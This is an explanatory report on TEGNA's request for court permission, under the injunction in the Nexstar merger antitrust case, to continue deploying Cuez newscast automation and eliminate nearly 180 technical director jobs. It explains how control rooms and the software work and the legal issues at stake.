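# TEGNA's request for court approval to automate newscast production and cut nearly 180 jobs

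## The request in brief, and the people and companies involved

TEGNA, an American owner of local television stations, has asked a federal judge in Sacramento, California, to modify a court order so it can continue installing Cuez, a newscast production system, at its stations. The plan would eliminate nearly 180 technical director positions and create some content production roles, according to Editor & Publisher's *TEGNA seeks court permission for automation rollout and nearly 180 job cuts*, a December 2, 2026 summary of reporting by the trade site The Desk. Technical directors work in the control room and put each camera, clip and graphic on air. TEGNA needs the judge's permission because Nexstar, a larger station owner, bought it in March 2026, and the judge, Troy Nunley, has ordered the two companies to remain separate until an antitrust case against the merger comes to trial.

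### How a local newscast reaches the air

A local newscast is built from a rundown, an ordered list of every item with its script, length, clips and graphics. The producer, who is a journalist, builds the rundown and decides which story leads and how long each one runs. She keeps moving and dropping items while the newscast is on air, because interviews run long and news breaks. Reporters, photographers and editors supply the material, and a different crew puts the newscast on air from the control room.

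Monitors on the control room wall show every available picture, including the studio cameras, recorded clips, graphics and live feeds from reporters in the field. The director watches them and gives the rest of the crew instructions over a headset. The technical director operates the video switcher, a console with rows of buttons, one for each source. One row selects the picture on air and another selects the next one. When the director gives the word, the technical director switches between them with a straight cut or a more elaborate effect. An audio operator opens and closes microphones and balances the studio sound with the sound of the clips. A graphics operator brings up names, places, maps and scores. Some stations also have people operating the cameras, teleprompter and clip player, although robotic cameras have reduced the number of people on the studio floor at many stations.

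In a report on a warehouse fire, for example, the anchor reads two sentences to camera one. Before she finishes, the director warns the crew that a clip is next, and then calls for it. Within about a second, the clip rolls, the technical director cuts to it, the audio operator mutes the anchor's microphone and turns up the clip's sound, and the graphics operator puts the street name across the bottom of the screen. Forty seconds later, the crew does much the same to switch to a reporter at the scene. If her signal drops out, the director and technical director have to find something else to show immediately.

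Everything in that sequence except the lost signal was in the rundown beforehand. Newscast automation depends on this, because the software triggers the switcher, audio, graphics and cameras from commands stored in the rundown. One person can then step through a newscast that used to need several people. Cuez is this kind of software.

Many stations already combine the jobs of director and technical director, so the same person chooses each shot and presses the button for it. If one of these stations loses its technical director, somebody else has to take over both tasks, whereas a station that keeps the roles separate still has a director in the room.

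At KENS, a TEGNA station in San Antonio, a producer appears to direct newscasts as well as produce them. FTVLive's *The Tegna Way* (2026), a July 6 post on a blog about the television news business, describes her Instagram page, which shows her using Cuez to do both jobs. The post adds that smaller markets had the software first and that it was now moving into bigger ones; San Antonio is the country's 31st-largest market. The page shows the arrangement in use at a fairly large station about five months before news of the request to the court, though it is weak evidence of how the whole company staffs its control rooms.

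TEGNA owns 64 stations, so cutting nearly 180 jobs would average a little under three per station. A station that airs news from early morning until late at night, seven days a week, needs roughly that many people to staff one control-room role. The cuts may well fall unevenly, but the total looks more like eliminating a role across most of the company than reducing the number of people in it.

### TEGNA, Nexstar and the plaintiffs

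TEGNA, based in McLean, Virginia, is a station group, a company that owns television stations in many cities. It has 64 stations in 51 markets. A market is a city and its surroundings, where stations compete for the same viewers and advertisers. Most stations in such groups are affiliates of ABC, CBS, Fox or NBC. They carry the network's national programs and produce their own local news, so each needs a control room and people to run it.

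Mike Steib, the chief executive who sold TEGNA to Nexstar, has since resigned all his positions. Patrick Paolini, who formerly ran advertising sales at Fox Television Stations, replaced him on June 1, 2026. TheWrap reported that the chief financial officer, the chief strategy officer and the chief experience officer were leaving at about the same time. Paolini's duties include "local journalism and production", so the control rooms are his responsibility.

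Nexstar was already the largest American station group before it bought TEGNA. It also owns the cable news channel NewsNation, and its founder, Perry Sook, still runs the company. With TEGNA it would reach 80 percent of the country's television households, according to Michigan Public's *2 local TV giants merged. Then a court stepped in* (2026), a report by NPR. The combined group has 265 stations according to the same report and 228 according to the court's April order. The difference is probably the stations that Nexstar operates for partner companies. Nexstar prefers to cite its share of all local stations in the United States, which it puts at 15 percent.

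Two sets of plaintiffs are suing. One is DIRECTV, a satellite television provider that pays local stations for the right to carry their broadcasts. If a station group and a provider cannot agree on a price, the provider's customers may lose the channels, and a group that owns more of the stations in a city can withhold more channels. DIRECTV argues that the merger would give Nexstar too much power in these negotiations. Nexstar's lead trial lawyer, Alex Okuliar, told the court that more stations do not necessarily mean more bargaining leverage. Nexstar also argues that DIRECTV wants an advantage in its next contracts and is presenting a dispute about money as an antitrust case.

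The other plaintiffs are 13 states. Eight sued first: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, North Carolina, Oregon and Virginia, all with Democratic attorneys general. Indiana, Kansas, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Vermont joined on April 30, making the coalition bipartisan, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Welcomes New States and Files Amended Complaint* (2026) announced. The states share DIRECTV's worry about prices, since viewers pay the carriage fees through their cable and satellite bills. They also object to the merger's effect on local news in markets where the two companies overlap. In Sacramento and San Diego, the combined company would own two of the four big network affiliates.

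The states' original complaint listed job cuts among the deal's harms, along with higher cable prices and damage to local news, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Sue to Stop Nexstar's $3.5 Billion Deal for Tegna* (2026). The judge who received the request to eliminate nearly 180 positions has therefore been hearing about layoffs since March.

### The purchase and the lawsuits

Nexstar announced the deal in August 2025. Press reports put the price at $6.2 billion including TEGNA's debt, or about $3.5 billion for the shares alone. The more exact figure for the shares is $3.54 billion, from a Reuters report that Virginia Business published as *Eight states, DirectTV sue to block Nexstar's plan to acquire rival Tegna* (2026).

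Nexstar needed approval from the Justice Department, which reviews mergers for harm to competition, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. The FCC also limits the share of households that one owner's stations may reach, and the limit is less than half of the 80 percent that the combined company would reach. The FCC says it can waive the limit, and its media bureau did so in March 2026 without a vote of the commissioners. President Trump had publicly urged approval the month before. Both agencies announced their clearance on the same day, and Nexstar disclosed that day that it had completed the purchase.

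The states filed their suit late on Wednesday, March 18, just before the merger closed. Andrew Jay Schwartzman, a public interest media lawyer, told NPR that the companies had apparently hurried in the hope of avoiding judicial review, and that their haste seemed to have "inflamed the judge". By the time Nunley first ruled, the merger had already closed and TEGNA's stations had received instructions to show the Nexstar logo at the end of their newscasts.

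Days later, in DIRECTV's case, he issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides, and the logos came off again. He combined the two suits, heard argument in early April and replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction on April 17. The defendants appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In mid-November the bar on integrating the companies was still in force, according to Editor & Publisher's *Nexstar fights to salvage media merger with TEGNA*. The trial is set for July 6, 2027, according to the caption of Plaintiff States and DIRECTV's *Plaintiffs' Notice and Motion for Clarification of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026).

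### Why a judge can keep TEGNA apart from its owner

A preliminary injunction is a court order that binds the parties until the case ends at trial. A judge grants one after an early look at the evidence, when the plaintiffs have a strong enough case and waiting would do harm that a later judgment could not repair. This injunction stops Nexstar and TEGNA from merging their businesses, but Nexstar still owns TEGNA because the sale had gone through a month earlier. The California Attorney General's office describes the injunction as "halting the merger", which is slightly misleading for that reason.

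Nunley's order is a hold-separate order, which means the buyer keeps the company it bought but must let it run independently. The order also requires TEGNA's managers to run the business in the ordinary course, or roughly as they ran it before the deal.

A court can do this even after two federal agencies have let a purchase through, because American antitrust law gives states and private companies their own right to sue over a merger, and federal clearance does not remove that right. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1990, *California v. American Stores*. A supermarket company had bought a rival, the Federal Trade Commission had approved the merger on conditions, and California sued the next day. The Court held that a judge in such a suit may order divestiture, the forced sale of a business to undo an unlawful merger.

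The companies are being kept apart for now so that, if the states and DIRECTV win in 2027, the court can still order Nexstar to sell TEGNA as a working competitor. Nexstar had told investors to expect savings of $300 million a year, and it planned to combine programming teams in cities such as Denver, Phoenix and Seattle. Once two newsrooms have merged and the surplus staff have found other work, a court cannot easily restore the second newsroom. Glenn Pomerantz, DIRECTV's lead trial lawyer, warned at the April hearing that if TEGNA were sold after such layoffs, it would lack the news staff to compete. Nexstar's lawyers argued that it was too late to undo the deal because TEGNA no longer existed as a separate company.

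Okuliar also objected at that hearing that a long separation would prevent Nexstar from investing in technology that could help the newscasts at its new stations. The December request is a harder case than the one Pomerantz described because it comes from TEGNA, for a system TEGNA is installing itself, and would not merge a TEGNA newsroom into a Nexstar one. But the employees who would lose their jobs are part of the company the court is trying to preserve, and if TEGNA dismissed nearly all its technical directors, it could not quickly return to running its control rooms by hand.

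The judge can grant the request. In an August 2026 ruling on a different dispute in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2026) restated the rule that a district court may clarify or modify the scope of its own injunction. Unless the judge modifies the order or the defendants win on appeal, it will stay as it is at least until the trial, which comes seven months after news of TEGNA's request.

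## The Cuez system and the work it takes over

Cuez comes from a small Belgian software company that was called TinkerList when it launched the product at IBC, a European broadcasting trade fair, and has since renamed itself after the product. TinkerList's press release for the launch, *Transforming Device Interconnectivity in Live Broadcasting and Media through APIs* (2023), describes a journalist uploading a video from Times Square straight into the rundown, where everyone working on the broadcast can open it at once. EVS, which makes equipment for live television, has invested less than €3 million in the company through shares and loans, according to TV Tech's *EVS Invests in TinkerList*.

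The company sells three products, which stations can buy separately. Journalists write in Storydesk, producers build the newscast in Rundown, and Automator operates the control room. Grass Valley's sales page *One rundown runs the whole show. Wherever it is* describes all three. Grass Valley is a large manufacturer of video switchers that now markets Cuez alongside its own equipment. Press reports say that TEGNA is deploying "Cuez" without specifying which products, but Automator is the one that could replace a technical director.

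### How a rundown operates the control room

Automator is an application for Windows and Mac computers that links the rundown to the studio's hardware and software, according to Cuez's online manual. A station can also run it in the cloud. The *Automator Lexicon*, Cuez's glossary for the product, lists switchers from Grass Valley, Blackmagic and EVS, graphics systems from Vizrt and Chyron, Calrec sound desks, and remote-controlled cameras from Canon and Panasonic. Newer links cover Sony's XVS switchers, a Tascam audio player and a Harmonic clip server, according to SVG Europe. A station can therefore change who operates its equipment without replacing most of it.

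Cuez divides a rundown into blocks, such as a clip or a caption. Before a newscast airs, someone has to decide which commands each kind of block will send to the equipment. Cuez's *How can I configure automation actions for a Block (or Item)* lists five ways to start these commands. "On Cue" commands run when the operator selects the block. "Steps" are extra buttons beside the block. "Timecode" commands run when a clip reaches a chosen point. "Next" commands use information about the following block, for example to show the host on a studio monitor which clip is coming. "Blur" commands run when the operator moves on, and can clear a caption that would otherwise stay on screen.

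The same manual page gives the example of playing a clip on vMix, a software switcher. When the operator selects the clip, Automator clears the old clips from the player's list. After 40 milliseconds it adds the new clip, after 300 it cuts to the player, and after 310 it starts playback. The pauses are there because each command has to finish before the next can work. One click starts all four commands, and the clip is on air about a third of a second later. Another setting alternates between two players so that one clip can follow another without a gap.

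Someone who understands switchers still has to set this up and get the delays right, but only once for each kind of block. They can then copy the result from one rundown to another. Part of a technical director's skilled work therefore moves from the live newscast to the preparation, which one engineer could in principle do for several stations with similar equipment.

Many newsrooms write their rundowns in older systems, such as ENPS or iNews, that they may not want to give up. Cuez connects to these through MOS, a standard protocol that newsroom systems use to exchange rundowns with control-room equipment. In April 2026 the company added Blockz, a feature that lets journalists place Automator's commands inside a rundown in the older system, according to its press release (Cuez, 2026).

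During the newscast, the operator sees the blocks as a list, with a red border around the active one, and clicks the next when its moment comes. The list can scroll by itself to keep the active block at the top. Some blocks have Step buttons as well. Cuez's *How can I create and use Steps in the Automator?* gives PLAY and STOP for a clip and IN and OUT for a caption as examples. Another row of buttons at the top of the screen, and shortcuts on the keyboard, can start actions that belong to no particular item. A station can also have Automator clear leftover captions from the previous show whenever somebody opens a new rundown, an example from Cuez's *What are Rundown events in the Automator?*

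### A two-minute segment, with and without a technical director

In this hypothetical segment, a city has closed a bridge after an inspection. The anchor introduces the story for 15 seconds, then a reporter at the bridge talks live for 35 seconds with her name in a caption. A 50-second clip of drivers and an engineer follows, and the reporter returns for the last 20 seconds. The left-hand crew has a separate director and technical director.

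| Time | On air | With a technical director | With a producer triggering stored cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Anchor, camera one | The director calls the shot, the technical director cuts to it, and the audio operator opens the anchor's microphone. | One click selects the camera and opens the microphone. |
| 0:15 | Reporter, live | The director calls the live feed, the technical director cuts to it, and the audio operator changes microphones. | One click changes picture and sound. |
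| 0:20 | Reporter's caption | The graphics operator brings the caption in and takes it out a few seconds later. | One click brings it in, and a stored command takes it out. |
| 0:50 | Clip | The director calls for the clip. The crew starts it, cuts to it and brings up its sound. | One click loads the clip, cuts to it and starts it. |
| 1:40 | Reporter, live | The director counts down the end of the clip and calls the live feed. The technical director cuts back to it. | A timecode command makes the cut just before the clip ends. |

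If nothing goes wrong, viewers would probably see no difference. The producer has clicked four times in two minutes, and the last cut may even be tidier than a manual one because it comes at the same point in the clip every time. The technical director in the other control room has only had to watch and switch, but the producer has also been doing her own job, which in those two minutes might mean shortening a script, checking how far behind the newscast is running and talking to the next reporter.

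Now suppose police confirm an explosion at a factory while the reporter is talking, and the producer wants the story on air right after the bridge. With a full crew, she tells the director over the headset, and the director tells everybody else. The graphics operator looks for a map, the technical director notes which camera comes next, and the audio operator expects a telephone interview. One of them may miss the instruction, but the producer can go back to writing the story while they work.

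With Cuez, the producer makes the change herself in the rundown, and Grass Valley promises that it reaches Automator instantly. If existing stories only need reordering, their commands move with them, and the software probably handles this better than a crew passing word around a room. A brand-new story, however, needs a script, a camera, a caption and the commands for each. Ready-made blocks would save time, but the producer has to assemble them while she is also responsible for what is on air.

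What happens next also depends on how she set up the end of the bridge clip. In one example from the manual, Automator cuts to a named camera 100 milliseconds before a clip ends. In another, from Cuez's guide to vMix, it starts whichever item comes next in the rundown. If the producer puts the factory story directly after the clip, only the second setting follows the new order. She would have to remember which setting she had used, or override it. The operator can always trigger the next item by hand.

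A lost live link is harder to handle. Frank Macek, a senior director at WKYC, TEGNA's station in Cleveland, describes the response in *Behind The Scenes* (Macek, 2025), a post on his blog about the station. Within seconds, somebody must take the dead shot off air, bring up a substitute clip or graphic, move the anchors to a new camera shot and tell the producer to change the rundown. With a technical director and a director in the room, the producer only has to change the rundown. If she is running the newscast alone, she doesn't need to be told about the change, but she has to do everything else herself.

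The loss of a picture is not one of the five ways to start a command. A station might be able to write a rule for it if its switcher reports a missing signal, though a frozen picture or a reporter with no sound would be harder to detect. More likely, the station prepares a button that cuts to the anchor, and the producer has to look up from her script in time to press it. In the bridge segment, she also has to remember the stored cut at 1:40, which would otherwise put the dead feed back on air.

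### Which parts are AI

Nothing in the illustration uses AI. Automator runs commands that a person has written, at times a person has chosen. Cuez's *How can I use Conditions in Automations?* shows that the rules allow only simple branching: a command can run always, only if a condition holds, or in one form if the condition holds and another if it does not. The same click under the same conditions always has the same result. No model analyzes the pictures to choose a shot, and the glossary has no entry for AI.

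Cuez sells AI features, mostly for the newsroom. Storydesk generates headlines and adapts a story for a website or social media, and AI agents can search the material stored in it. In its April 2026 press release, Cuez also described control-room assistants with voice commands to change a rundown, "smart cueing" and help with decisions during a broadcast. The company had demonstrated these with broadcasters and was still building them into the product. Some may have reached customers since, but there is no public sign that TEGNA's plan depends on them.

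Macek wrote in May 2025 that Cuez has "AI-enhanced sequencing". His account deserves some attention because he works for TEGNA, but he may have been using "AI" loosely. The manual's instructions for sequencing items involve only rules and timings, and almost a year after he wrote, the company described smart cueing as unfinished.

TEGNA has encouraged the same confusion between AI and automation. In a July 2025 memo, which appears in FTVLive's *Major Tegna Reorganization*, management told staff that the company had "embraced automation and AI" to raise productivity. TEGNA's *Exec Producer, Next Gen News*, a job advertisement from about the same time, sought a producer who would travel between newsrooms and coach them in using AI, automation and other new technology. AI may well be changing how TEGNA's journalists write and publish, but the technical directors stand to lose their jobs to stored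 commands, a much older technology.

### Earlier automation usually kept a director

Stations had been automating their control rooms for about two decades before Cuez appeared. Macek describes three established systems, Ross OverDrive, Grass Valley Ignite and Sony ELC, which can all change a camera, add a caption and play a clip at the press of one button. They took over much of the work of separate switcher, audio and graphics operators, and usually a director still ran the system.

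Before a newscast, according to Macek, directors check that the commands on each story match the script, go through difficult transitions with the producer and test the live shots. On air, they trigger the sequences, watch incoming feeds, talk to anchors and reporters, and take over by hand when something breaks. Macek regards Ross OverDrive as a favorite in control rooms that mix automated and manual work, and Sony ELC as strong in large markets where stations already own Sony equipment. He describes Cuez as a system that a director still operates. He likes its modern screen, its ease of use and the way the director can drag items around during a show.

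TEGNA has itself recruited for this arrangement, advertising for a director at WGRZ in Buffalo to run newscasts with "both production automation and manual switching operations." In May 2026 a job board carried a similar TEGNA post in Denver, titled *Newscast Director*. Macek's blog also listed openings at the end of 2025 for directors at TEGNA stations in Beaumont and Midland-Odessa, Texas, and in St. Louis, while other TEGNA stations were losing directors.

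Cuez differs from the older systems mainly in being easier to set up and use. It needs no special hardware, works with equipment from many manufacturers, and lets users build commands on screen without writing code. The company promises "a minimal learning curve" for everyone from journalists to technology managers. That is a sales claim, but it indicates whom the company expects to use the product. A station could more easily put a producer in charge of Cuez than of a system that took a specialist months to learn.

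The older systems did not guarantee a director's job, though. In *Frank's Take*, an opinion piece from the same month, Macek (2025) complains that producers in many markets already trigger automation, punch up live shots and cue graphics. He names OverDrive, Ignite and ELC as the systems behind the change and does not mention Cuez. So managers had begun to combine the producer's and director's jobs using software they already owned, and TEGNA could presumably install Cuez and keep its directors.

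### What is known of TEGNA's rollout

The first sign of the plan came in November 2024, well before Nexstar agreed to buy the company. FTVLive's *Producers Will Punch the Shows at Tegna Stations* (2024) reported that TEGNA had told directors in Sacramento, Spokane, Memphis, Huntsville and Louisville that it was eliminating their jobs. Unnamed sources told the blog that those stations would be the first to have producers run newscasts on a new cloud-based system. The post does not name the system. It was probably Cuez, which fits the description and which TEGNA later used, but TEGNA could have started with a different product.

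The producer at KENS in San Antonio is still the clearest example of the finished arrangement. But if the 2024 system in Sacramento was also Cuez, FTVLive was not quite right to describe KENS as a step up from smaller markets, because Sacramento is a larger market than San Antonio.

Paolini, the chief executive, visited WBIR in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2026, and an employee asked him whether and when Cuez was coming. According to one anonymous source in FTVLive's *Tegna's Boss Comes to Town* (2026), he answered that it was on track to arrive by the end of the first quarter of 2027, then held another meeting later that day to say he had misspoken. The source suspected that he was trying to stop people from leaving.

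The account of what the chief executive said rests on one anonymous employee, which is thin evidence. If it is right, TEGNA had a date for Knoxville some weeks before news of its court request came out, and that date fell before the antitrust trial. Paolini may have retracted the statement because he worried about resignations, as the source thought, because he realized the company could not promise a date while the injunction was in force, or because he had the wrong date.

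TEGNA has published no list of stations that use Cuez, so outsiders cannot tell how far the rollout has gone. Its request to "continue" deployment implies that a fair amount of the work remains.

Other station groups are also turning to automation. At KNOP, a Gray Media station in Nebraska, the anchor uses Cuez to handle technical tasks from the news desk, according to Cord Cutters News' *Computers Are Replacing News Staff*. That article mixes up the owners of several well-known stations, so its other details may be unreliable. E.W. Scripps, another large group, plans more automation, according to Pew Research Center.

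### The cases for and against

The plainest argument for Cuez is that it would save money. The Denver advertisement lists pay of 23 to 28, which must be dollars an hour, though the job board labels it as annual. Full-time wages at that rate are about $48,000 to $58,000 a year. If technical directors earn roughly the same, eliminating nearly 180 of them would save TEGNA about $9 million to $10 million a year before benefits. The net savings would be smaller, because TEGNA would have to pay for the software, whose price is not public, and for the people it hires for content.

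The case for automation also rests on those content roles. If software can put a routine newscast on air, a station may get more for its money by employing another person to gather or prepare news. Grass Valley also advertises consistency, promising "the same show, the same way, every time", and Cuez argues that good tools reduce the mental load on a small team. How much viewers benefit depends on how many new roles there are and what they involve. A local reporter would add something to a newscast that a person reformatting clips for social media would not. A technical director who loses a control room job may not get either position.

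In *Frank's Take*, Macek objects to giving the extra work to producers. He argues that a producer writing about a developing story cannot also check that a caption has the right typeface or that a robotic camera has reached its mark, and he believes the combined job is driving good producers out of the business. He accepts automation for repetitive tasks and doesn't want to return to the large crews of the past, but he wants a trained director to run the automation. His view calls for some caution because he is a director defending directors' work, though he also runs automated newscasts for a living and knows where they go wrong. FTVLive says more bluntly that the software probably won't improve what viewers see and that TEGNA cares only about the savings.

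One account of the combined job comes from an anchor at KRIV in Houston, who became popular online in 2026 with videos of herself producing and directing her own streaming newscast. NewscastStudio covered her in *Anchor produces and directs her own ‘incredibly stressful’ streaming newscast* (2026). KRIV is not a TEGNA station, and the story doesn't link her work to Cuez. Unlike the KENS producer, she also has to present the newscast.

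Measured evidence is scarcer. *Study* (Winslow, 2026), a report for the trade site TV Tech, covers research claiming that American broadcast journalists lose 75 percent of their time to technical "busy work". Quickplay, a video technology company, sponsored the research, which recommends more unified software. The figure seems too high to accept as stated, and the research did not test Cuez. Even if the figure were right, it would not settle the argument about producers, because a shared rundown might spare them a lot of copying and searching, but controlling the switcher would give them a new technical task.

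Macek and FTVLive don't count on-air mistakes before and after a station changed over, and Cuez and Grass Valley claim reliability without giving an error rate. None of them measures producers' hours or resignations at stations that use the system. TEGNA could provide much of the missing data. It has recordings of its newscasts, and the five stations that lost directors in 2024 have had producers at the controls long enough to build up a record. Automator also has an event log that shows which commands ran, in what order and how long each took, so an engineer could often tell a software fault from a late click by an overloaded producer.

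## The April 2026 injunction that keeps TEGNA separate from Nexstar

TEGNA needs court approval to replace its technical directors with Cuez because of a 52-page order that Judge Nunley issued on April 17, 2026. Another station group could make the same change without asking a judge. The lawsuit is mainly about what cable and satellite companies pay to carry local stations, but the order also covers control-room jobs because it preserves TEGNA as a whole company, including its staff.

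### From the restraining order to the injunction

Nunley granted the March restraining order to DIRECTV alone. It already covered all of TEGNA's operations, products and assets nationwide, according to Nexstar's *Opening Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026), filed with the appeals court in May. Before the order, Nexstar had begun to integrate TEGNA's staff and operations and had taken control of TEGNA's financial structure. The order stopped this and required Nexstar to explain why a longer-lasting injunction should not follow.

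Nunley then told both sides to look for changes to the emergency order that they could agree on. Nexstar proposed integrating all of TEGNA except its ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC stations in cities where Nexstar already owned an affiliate of one of those networks. The plaintiffs refused but agreed to some minor changes, which Nunley wrote into the injunction. The injunction did not exempt TEGNA's planned cost cuts, although the company asked for an exemption in April.

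### What the order requires

The injunction bans "all actions relating to integration and consolidation of Nexstar and TEGNA". Nexstar must maintain TEGNA as an independently managed and economically viable competitor, and may not "influence the management of the held-separate TEGNA business unit". In August Nunley clarified that the injunction also bars Nexstar's executives from TEGNA's board.

Nexstar must keep everything it acquired with TEGNA separate from its own business, including the stations and their licenses, the digital advertising platform Premion, and corporate departments such as accounting and IT. The separation also holds up changes that TEGNA's stations might have welcomed, since Nexstar had planned to give them access to its Washington bureau and its 24 state capital bureaus. It had also planned to speed up their move to ATSC 3.0, a newer broadcasting standard that allows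 better pictures and interactive services.

TEGNA's managers must run the business in the ordinary course, "consistent with pre-closing practices". The most important clause for the technical directors covers "station operations, staffing, promotional, advertising, sales, technical assistance, marketing, and merchandising support". According to Nexstar, this clause obliges the companies to maintain all of these at pre-merger levels.

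The order does have a term on staffing, but whether it forbids every layoff is less clear. Nexstar complained to the appeals court that the injunction stops TEGNA from cutting costs. An explicit ban on layoffs or cost cuts would have been the obvious thing to quote, but Nexstar relied on the staffing clause. The phrase about pre-existing levels is also Nexstar's summary, and Nexstar had a reason to make the order sound strict because it was arguing that the order went too far. A less strict reading might let TEGNA replace one job with another as long as the stations had as much support overall. Eliminating nearly 180 positions and creating only "some" new ones would be hard to reconcile even with that reading.

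### Why the judge expected the plaintiffs to win

A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the risk of irreparable harm, the hardship to each side, and the public interest.

DIRECTV and the states are suing under section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law that forbids a company to buy another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Because of the word "may", plaintiffs do not have to prove that prices have already gone up. Nunley found that the plaintiffs had shown a "reasonable probability of anticompetitive effect" (Michigan Public, 2026). That was enough for a prima facie case, which is strong enough to win unless the defendants rebut it.

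A court first has to decide which market the merger might harm. The plaintiffs proposed the market in which station owners sell companies such as DIRECTV permission to carry stations affiliated with the four big networks. They also said that each city and its surroundings was a separate market, because a viewer in Denver has no use for the NBC station in Phoenix. The merger gives Nexstar more than one big-network station in 31 of the 210 local markets in the United States. Nunley accepted both parts of this definition for the purposes of the injunction.

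The harm would come through bargaining over fees. Suppose a satellite company would lose 4,000 customers in a city if it lost either the NBC or the CBS station, but 12,000 if it lost both at once. Many customers put up with losing one station because they can still watch local news and football on the other, but they switch to a competitor if both are missing. Two separate owners can each threaten the loss of 4,000 customers, or 8,000 in total, while a single owner of both stations can threaten the loss of 12,000 and so ask for a higher fee.

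Mark Israel, an economist who gave evidence for Nexstar, disputed the assumption behind this kind of example. He argued that the big-network stations are complements, since a satellite company wants all of them in its package and does not choose between them. If customers insist on the full set, the company might lose 10,000 of them by losing either station and 12,000 by losing both, because most of the people who care would leave at the first blackout. Two separate owners could then each threaten a loss of 10,000 customers, or 20,000 in total, while a combined owner could threaten only 12,000, so by this reasoning the merger would not increase Nexstar's leverage.

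These numbers are invented, but evidence could do much to settle the disagreement. Station groups and providers have had many blackouts, and their records should show how many customers left when one station disappeared and how many left when two did. A trial is a much better place to examine those records than a hearing held weeks after the lawsuit began.

Nexstar's executives also said that the national networks' charges for programs, not the number of stations Nexstar owned, had pushed up carriage fees in the past. More than half of the carriage fees that local stations collect go to the networks. Israel added that streaming services limit what Nexstar can charge, because viewers cancel cable and satellite when their bills go up. The number of cable and satellite subscribers fell by nearly 60 percent between 2013 and 2025. Both points are probably true, but rising costs and greater leverage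 can push up fees at the same time, and people who still have satellite television may be the least willing to cancel.

Nexstar also argued that nothing urgent would happen before the trial. The FCC had required it to offer to extend expiring contracts at existing rates until November 30, 2026, and contracts covering about 70 percent of its subscriber base ran into 2027 or later. Nunley answered that companies start negotiating a renewal before the old contract runs out. His concern looks more pressing now than in April, since the FCC's date has passed and the trial is still seven months away.

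### How jobs came into an antitrust ruling

Section 7 protects competition, so a merger does not violate it merely by putting people out of work. Jobs were relevant to this case in two ways.

DIRECTV argued that it would be paying for a worse product because the merger would reduce local news in the overlap markets. The states made the same argument for households that buy satellite or cable packages. Two stations with separate newsrooms compete for stories and viewers, and an owner of both has less reason to pay for two reporters at the same city council meeting. Nunley accepted the alleged harm to local news for purposes of the injunction.

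Layoffs also mattered to the remedy, because Nunley found that integration would bring newsroom layoffs that would make a later divestiture harder. A union president's written statement to the court supported this finding. A buyer could not use a newsroom that no longer exists to compete, so the damage would be irreparable even if every dismissed journalist received generous compensation.

Nexstar's own plans for savings and combined teams made job losses likely, so the prediction didn't depend only on the word of a union president, who has an obvious interest in preventing layoffs. The defendants have yet to test the evidence at a full trial.

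The judge's finding was about newsrooms, so it applies less clearly to technical directors, who work in the control room, than to reporters. TEGNA is also installing Cuez for itself, so a buyer would get stations already equipped to put newscasts on air. If the system works well, the court could still order a sale, and the new owner might welcome the lower wage bill. If it works badly, the buyer would have to recruit and train nearly 180 people while competing with Nexstar, which would have kept whatever staff it wanted at its own stations. The judge's reasoning about divestiture therefore makes the reliability of Cuez legally relevant.

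### Keeping TEGNA viable and keeping its staff

The order requires TEGNA to remain economically viable, follow its pre-closing practices and maintain staffing. These requirements may conflict if TEGNA needs to cut costs to stay viable.

Nexstar emphasized this point in its appeal. Before the merger, TEGNA had announced cost reductions of $90 million to $100 million, some of which it delayed because of the deal. TEGNA now has neither the savings nor the help of a larger owner. Nexstar called this a "straightjacket" and said TEGNA might not survive until the case ends. It cited the FCC's finding that separate ownership in the 31 overlap markets would eventually be "the death of at least one news organization".

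The word "eventually" is important there because the FCC's finding was about the long decline of local television, while the injunction has to keep TEGNA going for less than 15 months, from April 2026 to the trial. Eliminating the technical directors would save perhaps $9 million to $10 million a year, around a tenth of the cost reductions TEGNA had announced. That would help, but it is hard to believe that the company's survival until July depends on it. TEGNA would have a better argument if it could show that many other small savings were being held up in the same way, or that advertisers were leaving faster than it expected.

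The phrase "consistent with pre-closing practices" is also open to dispute. If FTVLive was right about the five stations that lost their directors in 2024, replacing control-room staff with software was already a TEGNA practice before the merger closed. A manager could be accused of departing from the ordinary course either by stopping the rollout halfway or by finishing it.

The staffing clause conflicts with that reading, though the reading has some merit. It would also let TEGNA eliminate almost an entire occupation while claiming to operate as before. The injunction is supposed to preserve the company as it existed in March 2026, and starting a plan at a few stations is different from completing it at all of them. TEGNA asked for permission, which suggests that its lawyers did not want to rely on that reading.

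### Nexstar's objections to the order's reach

Nexstar disputes nearly everything in the ruling, but its most serious objection is to the scope of the injunction. Nexstar argues that the plaintiffs complained about 31 markets, while Nunley's order covers all 51 where TEGNA operates. In the other 20, the merger did not give Nexstar a second big-network station. The order also covers smaller stations without a big-network affiliation, which the plaintiffs say have no effect on the fees at issue.

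Nunley answered in a footnote that an order limited to the local markets would "put any possible divestiture remedy at risk". He also accepted that the harm could spread beyond the 31 markets, because Nexstar could use its greater leverage there to raise fees nationwide.

Nexstar says this contradicts the rest of the ruling. If the judge treats each city as a separate market when looking for harm, he should do the same when choosing a remedy. This is a fair criticism, but both sides have described the business as local or national depending on what they needed to prove. On Nexstar's side, Israel told the district court that station groups and providers negotiate over all their stations together, not city by city. If so, extra leverage in Sacramento could easily affect the price DIRECTV pays for a station elsewhere, and a national remedy makes more sense.

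The argument about divestiture is a closer call. Nexstar points out that the Justice Department's settlements in earlier broadcasting cases required the sale of particular stations, not whole companies. Each station has its own license, and Nexstar has sold individual stations before. In this deal, it agreed with the FCC to sell six, five of them in the overlap markets. Nexstar argues that the plaintiffs could win, at most, the sale of TEGNA's big-network stations in the 31 markets, so the court has no reason to protect anything else.

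TEGNA's stations can be sold individually, but they might do less for competition that way. They share managers, advertising sales, technology and bargaining power, and a buyer of a scattered set would have to find all of these elsewhere. Another large station group could supply them, but selling to one might create new overlaps. To restore TEGNA as an independent competitor, a court would need the company's central departments, which would be among the first things Nexstar merged.

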